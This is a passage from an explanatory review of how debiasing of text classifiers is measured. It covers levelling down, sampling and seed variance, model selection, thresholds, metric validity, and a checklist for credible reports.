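For classification, the closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' BERT model trained on all three attributes together. On Civil Comments, CDA cut the model's counterfactual gaps from 3.99 to 0.60 for race, 0.96 to 0.46 for gender and 1.76 to 0.71 for religion, so swapping terms for one attribute did not prevent improvement on the others. However, the model's FPR disparity for race rose from 0.02 to 6.38 points, much as it did for the BERT model trained on race alone, so the other attributes are unlikely to be the cause.

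### Methods that do not name the groups

Group-agnostic methods do not require choosing an attribute in advance. One draws on the stereotype content model, a psychological theory that people judge social groups by their warmth and competence. If stereotypes about all groups share these two dimensions, changing how a model represents warmth and competence might reduce several biases at once.

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tried this on LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text. The task was to predict which human rights articles a court case involved. During training, a penalty pushed apart the representations of 38 pairs of opposites related to warmth or competence.

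The penalty did not reduce bias. Averaged over five training runs, the demographic parity gap went from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. Pairing the words at random had no clear effect on the gaps, nor did a conventional penalty on gender pairs such as "man" and "woman".

This is weak evidence against group-agnostic methods in general. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that pushing opposites apart does not remove the link between a group and a trait. Their gender metric also compared the 931 test cases with a gender keyword to the 69 without one, so it is a poor measure of how the classifier treats women compared with men.

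Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had more success by finding the cues automatically. A language model read comments without their labels and proposed patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. The researchers kept the patterns associated with a label, then edited comments to remove a pattern and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. They then retrained only the classifier's last layer on data in which each pattern occurred equally often with each label.

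Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest of 16 accuracies, measured separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities. For BERT, it rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that an earlier study achieved with hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

The patterns covered six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female". This may be because the search keeps only strong associations, and toxicity is less strongly associated with mentions of women and men than with mentions of groups such as gay people. A developer concerned about gender would still have to specify gender terms.

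The benefit also depended on how Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns. When they built a bias-only model from the patterns, in the style of Clark and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% when they built it from the ten words most associated with the labels. The classifier that used the patterns wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities, but it missed more toxic comments about each of them.

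## How can a fairness score improve when the classifier has not become fairer?

Ravuru and Srivastava's classifier reduced one kind of error but increased another. Some improvements in fairness scores reflect even less real progress. A gap between two groups can shrink because the classifier gets worse for one of them, because of chance, or because researchers pick the model, threshold or test sentences that make the gap look small. An accurate score can also fail to measure the harm that people worry about.

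### Levelling down

If a classifier catches 90% of the toxic comments about group A and 70% of those about group B, a platform could close the gap by ignoring two of every nine flags on comments about A, chosen at random. This would lower A's TPR to 70%. Nothing would improve for B, and 20 more of every 100 toxic comments about A would stay online. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random has no gaps at all, and the classifiers that projection ruined were similar.

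*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. Equalising TPRs with the least loss of accuracy usually means raising the rate for the worse-served group and lowering it for the better-served one. A method designed only to close the gap will therefore tend to level down, even if nobody intended it. The article objects that lowering one group's rate does not directly help the other. This objection is weaker when the classifier is used to allocate something scarce, such as job interviews, because a place that one group loses can go to another. It is much stronger in toxicity detection, where missing more of the abuse aimed at one group does not protect any other group.

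Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, looked for this kind of harm in Bias in Bios. They trained a simple classifier five times with each of four methods: CDA, INLP, a method that enforces equal opportunity, and decoupling, which trains a separate classifier for each gender. The gap is the root mean square of the TPR gaps over the 28 occupations, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

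| Method | Accuracy | Gap | TPR, women | TPR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89 | 15.65 | 80.58 | 78.70 |
| Equal opportunity | 72.81 | 11.98 | 73.35 | 71.41 |
| Decoupling | 79.87 | 15.61 | 80.57 | 78.67 |
| CDA | 79.79 | 14.15 | 80.56 | 78.51 |
| INLP | 78.14 | 12.11 | 78.90 | 76.77 |

All four methods narrowed the gap, but they also lowered the TPR for both women and men. Zhu and colleagues conclude that debiasing harmed every group, including the one it should have helped. The figures support this for equal opportunity, which lowered the TPR by about seven points for each gender, and for INLP, which lowered it by about two. CDA and decoupling lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.19 points, which hardly counts as harm.

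Individual occupations show the difference between levelling down and a real improvement more clearly.

| Occupation and method | TPR, men | TPR, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, equal opportunity | 62.4 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 36.9 | 26.2 → 3.3 |
| Nurse, equal opportunity | 70.4 → 69.9 | 80.5 → 69.9 | 10.1 → 0.2 |
| Teacher, equal opportunity | 45.4 → 34.5 | 59.0 → 36.7 | 13.6 → 2.1 |
| Rapper, CDA | 84.1 → 83.9 | 68.5 → 82.6 | 15.6 → 1.3 |

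The gap for surgeons almost closed because the classifier recognised far fewer men, while women gained less than one point. For teachers, both genders lost more than ten points. With CDA, by contrast, the gap for rappers closed because the classifier recognised more women.

Equal opportunity narrowed the TPR gap between genders in 17 of the 28 occupations, but in all 17 the gender with the higher TPR saw its TPR fall. The other gender's TPR also fell in nine of these occupations and rose in the remaining eight.

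Readers can detect levelling down if researchers report each group's rates before and after debiasing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, the gap must shrink and the worse-served group must do no worse than before. None of the four methods met this standard in more than half of the occupations. Decoupling did best but barely reduced the overall gap, so avoiding harm is not enough to make a method useful.

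### Chance and the number of texts

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a different gap. For two groups with FPRs of a and b, measured on n₁ and n₂ harmless texts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the gap is

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n₁ + b(1 − b)/n₂)

The table applies this formula to a classifier with an FPR of 20% for group A and 10% for group B. Group B has 1,500 harmless comments in both rows.

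| Harmless comments about A | Wrongly flagged | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 10 points | −10.3 to 30.3 |
| 1,500 | 300 | 10 points | 7.5 to 12.5 |

With 15 comments, the data are compatible with a large bias against A, no bias, or a bias against B. If a debiased classifier stops flagging one of the three comments, A's FPR falls to 13.3% and the gap to 3.3 points. A paper could report this as a two-thirds reduction in bias.

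The formula is unreliable for such small counts. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of formula only if each group has at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updates on the data. For the 15 comments, that interval runs from about −3 to 36 points, which still includes zero.

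Some groups are too small to show any bias. If 90% of all people receive an unfavourable decision, all 34 members of a group could still receive it by chance, with a probability of 0.9³⁴, or 2.8%. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that the group would need at least 35 members to show bias. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean result in a medical audit may mean that there is no disparity, that the audit examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and the printed output looks the same in all three cases.

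Dialect studies often have this problem. Halevy and colleagues repeated their tests with a stricter rule for identifying AAE, which left the Founta test set with seven AAE tweets and 9,079 in standard English. Their tables also print a zero where a metric is missing or would require dividing by zero, which a reader could easily mistake for a perfect score.

One remedy is to count only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the significant excess as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. In the example above, the excess is 0 points with 15 comments and 7.5 points with 1,500. A zero means only that the sample is too small to establish a gap at the chosen confidence level.

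How many texts does a claim need? To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/(a − b)²

Detecting a gap between FPRs of 12.5% and 7.5% takes about 560 harmless texts per group, while detecting a gap between 11% and 9% takes about 3,500. Detecting a five-point gap in TPRs around 80% takes about 1,000 toxic texts per group. If a tenth of the comments are toxic, researchers must label 10,000 comments about each group to find that many.

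Ethayarajh (2020) gives a much higher figure in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*. He calculated that if a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to is five points more accurate on sentences with stereotypical gender roles, a researcher would need 11,903 sentences to call it biased with 95% confidence. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for this test, has 3,160, which is enough to establish only gaps of 9.75 points or more. However, Ethayarajh used a cautious bound and assumed the largest possible variance, which would occur only if the program got nearly every sentence wrong. The ordinary formula requires at most about 1,540 sentences. His warning that datasets can be too small to establish bias still holds for small gaps, but WinoBias can establish smaller gaps than he calculated.

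Testing both classifiers on the same texts makes a change easier to detect. Say the original classifier wrongly flags 225 of 1,500 harmless comments about A (15%) and 150 of 1,500 about B (10%). The debiased classifier no longer flags 40 of those 225 comments about A but wrongly flags 10 others, and its decisions on B stay the same. The gap falls from 5 to 3 points. Separate intervals for the two gaps overlap widely, since each has a margin of more than two points. An interval calculated from the changed decisions is narrower because there are only 50 of them, and it puts the reduction between 1.1 and 2.9 points.

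Testing many groups separately also risks false alarms. If a classifier is fair in all 28 occupations and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%, assuming the tests are independent. A correction for multiple tests reduces this risk but makes real gaps harder to detect.

### Chance and the number of training runs

Training is also random, because the program sets some initial weights at random and shuffles the training examples before each pass. A number called the seed determines these choices. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, trained 14 language models on toxicity data with different seeds. They measured the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between texts that mention a topic, such as religion, and texts that do not. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, the balanced accuracy of DeBERTa-large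 stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A researcher who ran each method only once could easily have mistaken this variation for the effect of debiasing. On the larger Jigsaw dataset, the gaps varied by up to 0.05.

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) traced most of this variation to the order of the training examples. They trained a small network 50 times with the same order but different initial weights, and its fairness barely varied. When they fixed the initial weights and changed the order, fairness varied as much as when both changed. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. The variation also persisted with three debiasing methods, including reweighting.

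Fairness also changed from one pass through the data to the next, so Ganesh and colleagues suggest using the variation within one run to estimate the variation between runs, which takes less compute than training repeatedly. They used tabular records and photographs and trained for 300 passes. Baldini and colleagues trained their classifiers for one to three passes, so this method may not work for models like BERT.

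An average score can vary little between models even when their scores for single categories vary widely. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared language models that differed only in their random seed. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores were within 3.94 points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points.

A researcher needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of d, where s is the standard deviation of results between runs. If s is 2 points, detecting an improvement of 3 points takes about seven runs of each method, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes more than 60. Chen and colleagues' result for CDA on the biographies was a drop of 0.59 points with a standard deviation of about 0.8, and detecting a drop of that size would take about 30 runs of each method instead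 of three.

More runs cannot make up for a small test set. If ten classifiers are tested on the same 15 comments, all ten scores depend on which 15 were sampled. A small training set can also make the scores unreliable. When *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) varied the amount of training data from Bias in Bios, the metrics were too unstable at small sizes to support any conclusion about the biases.

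### Choosing the best of many models

Researchers usually train many versions of a classifier and report one. If a debiasing method has no effect and its versions have an average gap of 6 points with a standard deviation of 2, the smallest gap among five versions will be about 3.7 points on average, and the smallest among 20 about 2.3. Reporting only the best of 20 would make the method appear to remove more than half of the bias.

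If the variation comes from the small test set, the chosen classifier is no fairer than the others. If it comes from training, that classifier may have a smaller gap, but the method is not the reason. Retraining with new seeds and testing on new texts separates these cases. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that the seeds with the least biased scores differed between benchmarks, so a seed that scores well on one may not do so on another. Ganesh and colleagues found that someone who controls the order of the data can deliberately widen or narrow the gap within one pass through the data, even when a debiasing method is in use.

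Choosing by a fairness metric alone favours classifiers that level down, and choosing by accuracy alone ignores fairness. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two in one figure, the distance to the optimum (DTO):

DTO = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²)

Fairness here is 1 minus the combined gap, so a perfect classifier has a DTO of 0. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.82 and a fairness of 0.58 has a DTO of 0.457. Losing two points of accuracy and gaining ten points of fairness lowers its DTO to 0.377. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.30 has a DTO of 0.702 even with a fairness of 0.95.

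Han and colleagues compared four debiasing methods on Bias in Bios, with groups defined by both gender and economic status. They used each of seven rules to choose one version of each method on validation data, then calculated the chosen version's DTO on the test data. The table shows the results for four of the rules. DTO is multiplied by 100, and lower values are better.

| Rule for choosing the version | INLP | One adversary | Several adversaries | Adversary given the true label |
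|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, with at most 10 points of accuracy lost | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Each method wins under one of these rules. Researchers could therefore make a new method look best by choosing a suitable rule, perhaps without noticing. To avoid choosing a rule, Han and colleagues also plot the best fairness each method achieves at each level of accuracy and measure the area under the curve. By this measure, using several adversaries did slightly better than using the adversary with the true label (44.5 against 44.0), and INLP did worst (39.8).

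DTO gives accuracy and fairness equal weight, which a hospital or a court might reject. It also does not always detect levelling down, so readers still need each group's rates. Calculated from Zhu and colleagues' results, with fairness as 1 minus their gap, DTO is 0.255 without debiasing and 0.297 with equal opportunity, so it correctly scores that method as worse. But it is 0.250 with INLP, a slight improvement, although INLP lowered the TPR for both women and men.

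### Thresholds, test sets and wording

A gap can close at one threshold and open at another. The table shows invented scores for 100 harmless comments about each of two groups.

| Score | Comments about A | Comments about B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 18 | 10 |
| Above 0.8 | 2 | 10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 20% for both groups. At 0.8, it is 2% for A and 10% for B. If a platform sends comments that score above 0.5 to moderators and automatically deletes those above 0.8, the classifier looks fair when selecting comments for review but wrongly deletes comments about B at five times the rate for A. Researchers can reveal this by reporting the gap at every threshold a platform might use.

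Comparing average scores does not solve the problem. As *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* explains, two groups whose scores lie just on opposite sides of the threshold have almost the same average but opposite decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, if all comments about A score 0.49 and all comments about B score 0.51, the averages differ by only 0.02 but the flag rates differ by 100 percentage points. If the scores are instead 0.60 and 0.95, the averages differ by 0.35 even though the classifier flags every comment in both groups.

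The choice of test texts also matters. For example, balancing a test set with swapped copies changed which of RoBERTa's biases looked worst. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) reports that a model predicting public health insurance coverage can get very different fairness scores depending only on how it is evaluated. Someone could exploit this to present a discriminating model as fair, which the study calls fairness hacking. It proposes a multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the reasonable evaluation choices and calculate the score for every combination. Three thresholds, four ways of selecting the test texts and five metrics would give 60 scores. If the debiased classifier does better in 55 of them, the choice of evaluation cannot explain much of the improvement. If it does better in only 31, the improvement may depend on that choice.

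Template sentences need particular care because researchers write them. Suppose a test combines ten harmless templates with 50 identity terms to make 500 sentences. If the classifier wrongly flags two of the templates whatever the term, its FPR is 20%, and rewording one template could halve it. Treating the 500 sentences as independent gives a margin of error of 3.5 points, but they share ten templates, and ten independent sentences would have a margin of about 25 points. The Dutch study discussed earlier, with 34 templates and 85 terms, also provides far less evidence than its number of sentences suggests.

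In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared two ways of testing language models for the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, and found that wording affected one more than the other. The first, like CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities of two sentences. In the second, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether "Some people are sinful" follows from "Some people are LGBTQ+". Scores from the second test were more sensitive to the wording of the contrasting sentence, which names a majority group.

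A basic check is to repeat the test with several equivalent wordings and report the range of scores. *BiAxisBias* (2026) does this with five phrasings of each statement, and also examines whether the ranking of the models stays the same.

### Does the score measure unfairness?

A score may stay the same across samples, seeds and wordings and still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to this problem. Researchers can't observe fairness, intelligence or socioeconomic status directly, so they infer them from things they can count. The paper distinguishes the reliability of a measurement, which is whether repeated measurements agree, from its validity, which is whether it captures the intended concept.

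Validity involves several questions. Content validity concerns whether a measurement covers every important part of the concept. Convergent validity concerns whether it agrees with other measurements of the same concept, and consequential validity concerns the effects of using it. A small FPR gap on comments that mention Muslims, for instance, does not measure how much abuse the classifier misses or how it treats Muslim writers. If a platform rewards its engineers for reducing that gap, they may neglect both problems.

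Felkner and colleagues' study is a test of convergent validity, and the metrics did badly. Across six models with and without debiasing, the scores from the two tests were only weakly related, with one explaining at most 33% of the variation in the other. Debiasing could also move them in opposite directions. After BERT-large (the version that distinguishes capital letters) had further training on news about LGBTQ+ people, its score on the probability test fell from 70.7 to 58.5, where 50 means no bias, but its score on the other test rose from 63.2 to 79.5. Felkner and colleagues trained each model for the other test only once, so chance may account for part of the rise. Still, a developer who used only the probability test would have considered the debiasing a success.

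Choosing a valid measurement also requires knowing which harm it should detect. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found that the papers often gave vague reasons, or none, for calling something biased, and often used methods that did not match those reasons. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Blodgett's 2021 review of tests such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs found similar vagueness in the sentence pairs, many of which expressed no clear stereotype, or differed in more than the group they named.

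A classifier can have equal error rates for two groups and still lead to more harm for one of them. If it wrongly removes 100 of 1,000 harmless comments about each of two groups, A and B, the FPR gap is zero. But if moderators then restore 40 of the removed comments about A and 80 of those about B, 60 comments about A stay deleted, compared with 20 about B. The FPR gap doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only the classifier's decisions, not what people do with them.

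A score also doesn't show how a classifier treats groups that nobody listed separately. For example, if 900 harmless comments about gay people have an FPR of 8% and 100 about transgender people have an FPR of 26%, the combined FPR is 9.8%. This looks fair if the FPR for other comments is 10%. Baldini and colleagues found that debiasing helped some groups more than others. They adjusted BERT's scores after training, which reduced the gap between comments that mention religion and those that do not from 0.18 to 0.08. The gap fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for comments about Muslims but stayed at 0.06 for comments about Jews. A similar adjustment for gender halved the overall gap from 0.10 to 0.05, but the gap for LGBT people stayed at 0.15.

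When researchers infer people's groups, mistakes in the inference usually shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose the true FPR is 20% for speakers of AAE and 10% for others, and a dialect detector is wrong about 30% of the tweets it assigns to each group. The measured FPRs are then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17% and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13%, so a gap of 10 points is measured as 4. This holds if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the toxicity classifier's. If the detector and the classifier react to the same phrases, the measured gap could instead be too large. A stricter detector makes fewer mistakes but finds fewer tweets, as Halevy and colleagues' seven detectors show.

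Defenders of the metrics can reply that an imperfect measurement is much better than none. Simple template sentences were enough to expose Perspective's errors with the word "gay". Imperfect metrics can also be good enough for comparing classifiers. The faulty dialect detector above would shrink gaps of 10 and 5 points to 4 and 2, but the classifiers would stay in the same order. Felkner and colleagues similarly recommend using both of their tests, together with tests of the finished application, after getting conflicting results. In the second test, some debiased models still associated LGBTQ+ people with drug use and abnormality, although the first test had suggested that these stereotypes were gone.

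Fairness metrics are more useful for finding problems than for declaring success. A large gap on enough well-labelled texts is good evidence that something is wrong, but a small gap is evidence only about the groups, texts and harms in the test. Hidden gender information or biased test labels can make even that evidence misleading.

### What a credible report of debiasing contains

Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, propose a standard information sheet for bias mitigation methods. It has six sections:

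- Metadata: the name, authors, version and licence of the software.
- Method description: what the method changes, and for which tasks and types of data.
- Pipeline architecture: the stage at which it acts and the models it works with.
- Fairness type: the definition of fairness, the kinds of protected attributes it can handle, and whether it guarantees a result.
- Implementation constraints: programming language, compatible packages and data format.
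- Tested use cases: the datasets on which anyone has tested it, with notes on performance.

The researchers checked the documentation of 20 methods from five software toolkits for such information. The documentation for 13 methods did not clearly state which kinds of protected attributes the method could handle, such as several groups or several attributes at once. The project's website launched with sheets for 24 methods.

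A sheet would help a developer rule out unsuitable methods, such as one that needs group labels the developer lacks. However, the sheet describes a method's design, and none of its listed fields requires confidence intervals, the number of training runs or each group's error rates. Defrance and colleagues also warn that documentation cannot replace an analysis of the setting, and that the right response to a bias is sometimes not technical.

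A report of results therefore needs more than a fairness score. Han and colleagues' checklist includes the number of texts with each combination of group and label, the metric, and the formulas that combine groups and classes, with reasons for choosing them. The table adds the checks described above, with entries for an invented toxicity classifier based on the earlier example in which 50 decisions changed.

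| What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Method and target | Reweighting, aimed at selection bias with identity terms as the cue |
| Harm and groups | Wrongful removal of harmless comments that mention Muslims, compared with Christians; human raters identified the mentions |
| Test data | Real comments without swapped copies, 1,500 harmless and 200 toxic for each group |
| Label quality | Two trained raters checked 300 of the labels and disagreed with 4% |
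| FPR before and after | Muslims 15% and 13%, Christians 10% and 10% |
| TPR before and after | Muslims 80% and 80%, Christians 80% and 79% |
| Uncertainty from the texts | FPR gap down by 2.0 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.9); margin of about 8 points on each TPR gap |
| Uncertainty from training | 20 runs of each method; average reduction 2.1 points, standard deviation 1.5 |
| Selection | 12 settings tried; lowest DTO on separate validation comments |
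| Sensitivity | FPR gap after debiasing of 3.0 points at a threshold of 0.5 and 4.5 points at 0.8 |
| Second kind of metric | Counterfactual gap down from 6.0 to 4.8 points |
| Not tested | Other religions, the writers' own religion, dialect, languages other than English |

These entries show that, at a threshold of 0.5, the debiased classifier wrongly flags 30 fewer of the 1,500 harmless comments about Muslims, but it still flags such comments 1.3 times as often as harmless comments about Christians. The 200 toxic comments per group are too few to show whether debiasing made it worse at catching abuse.
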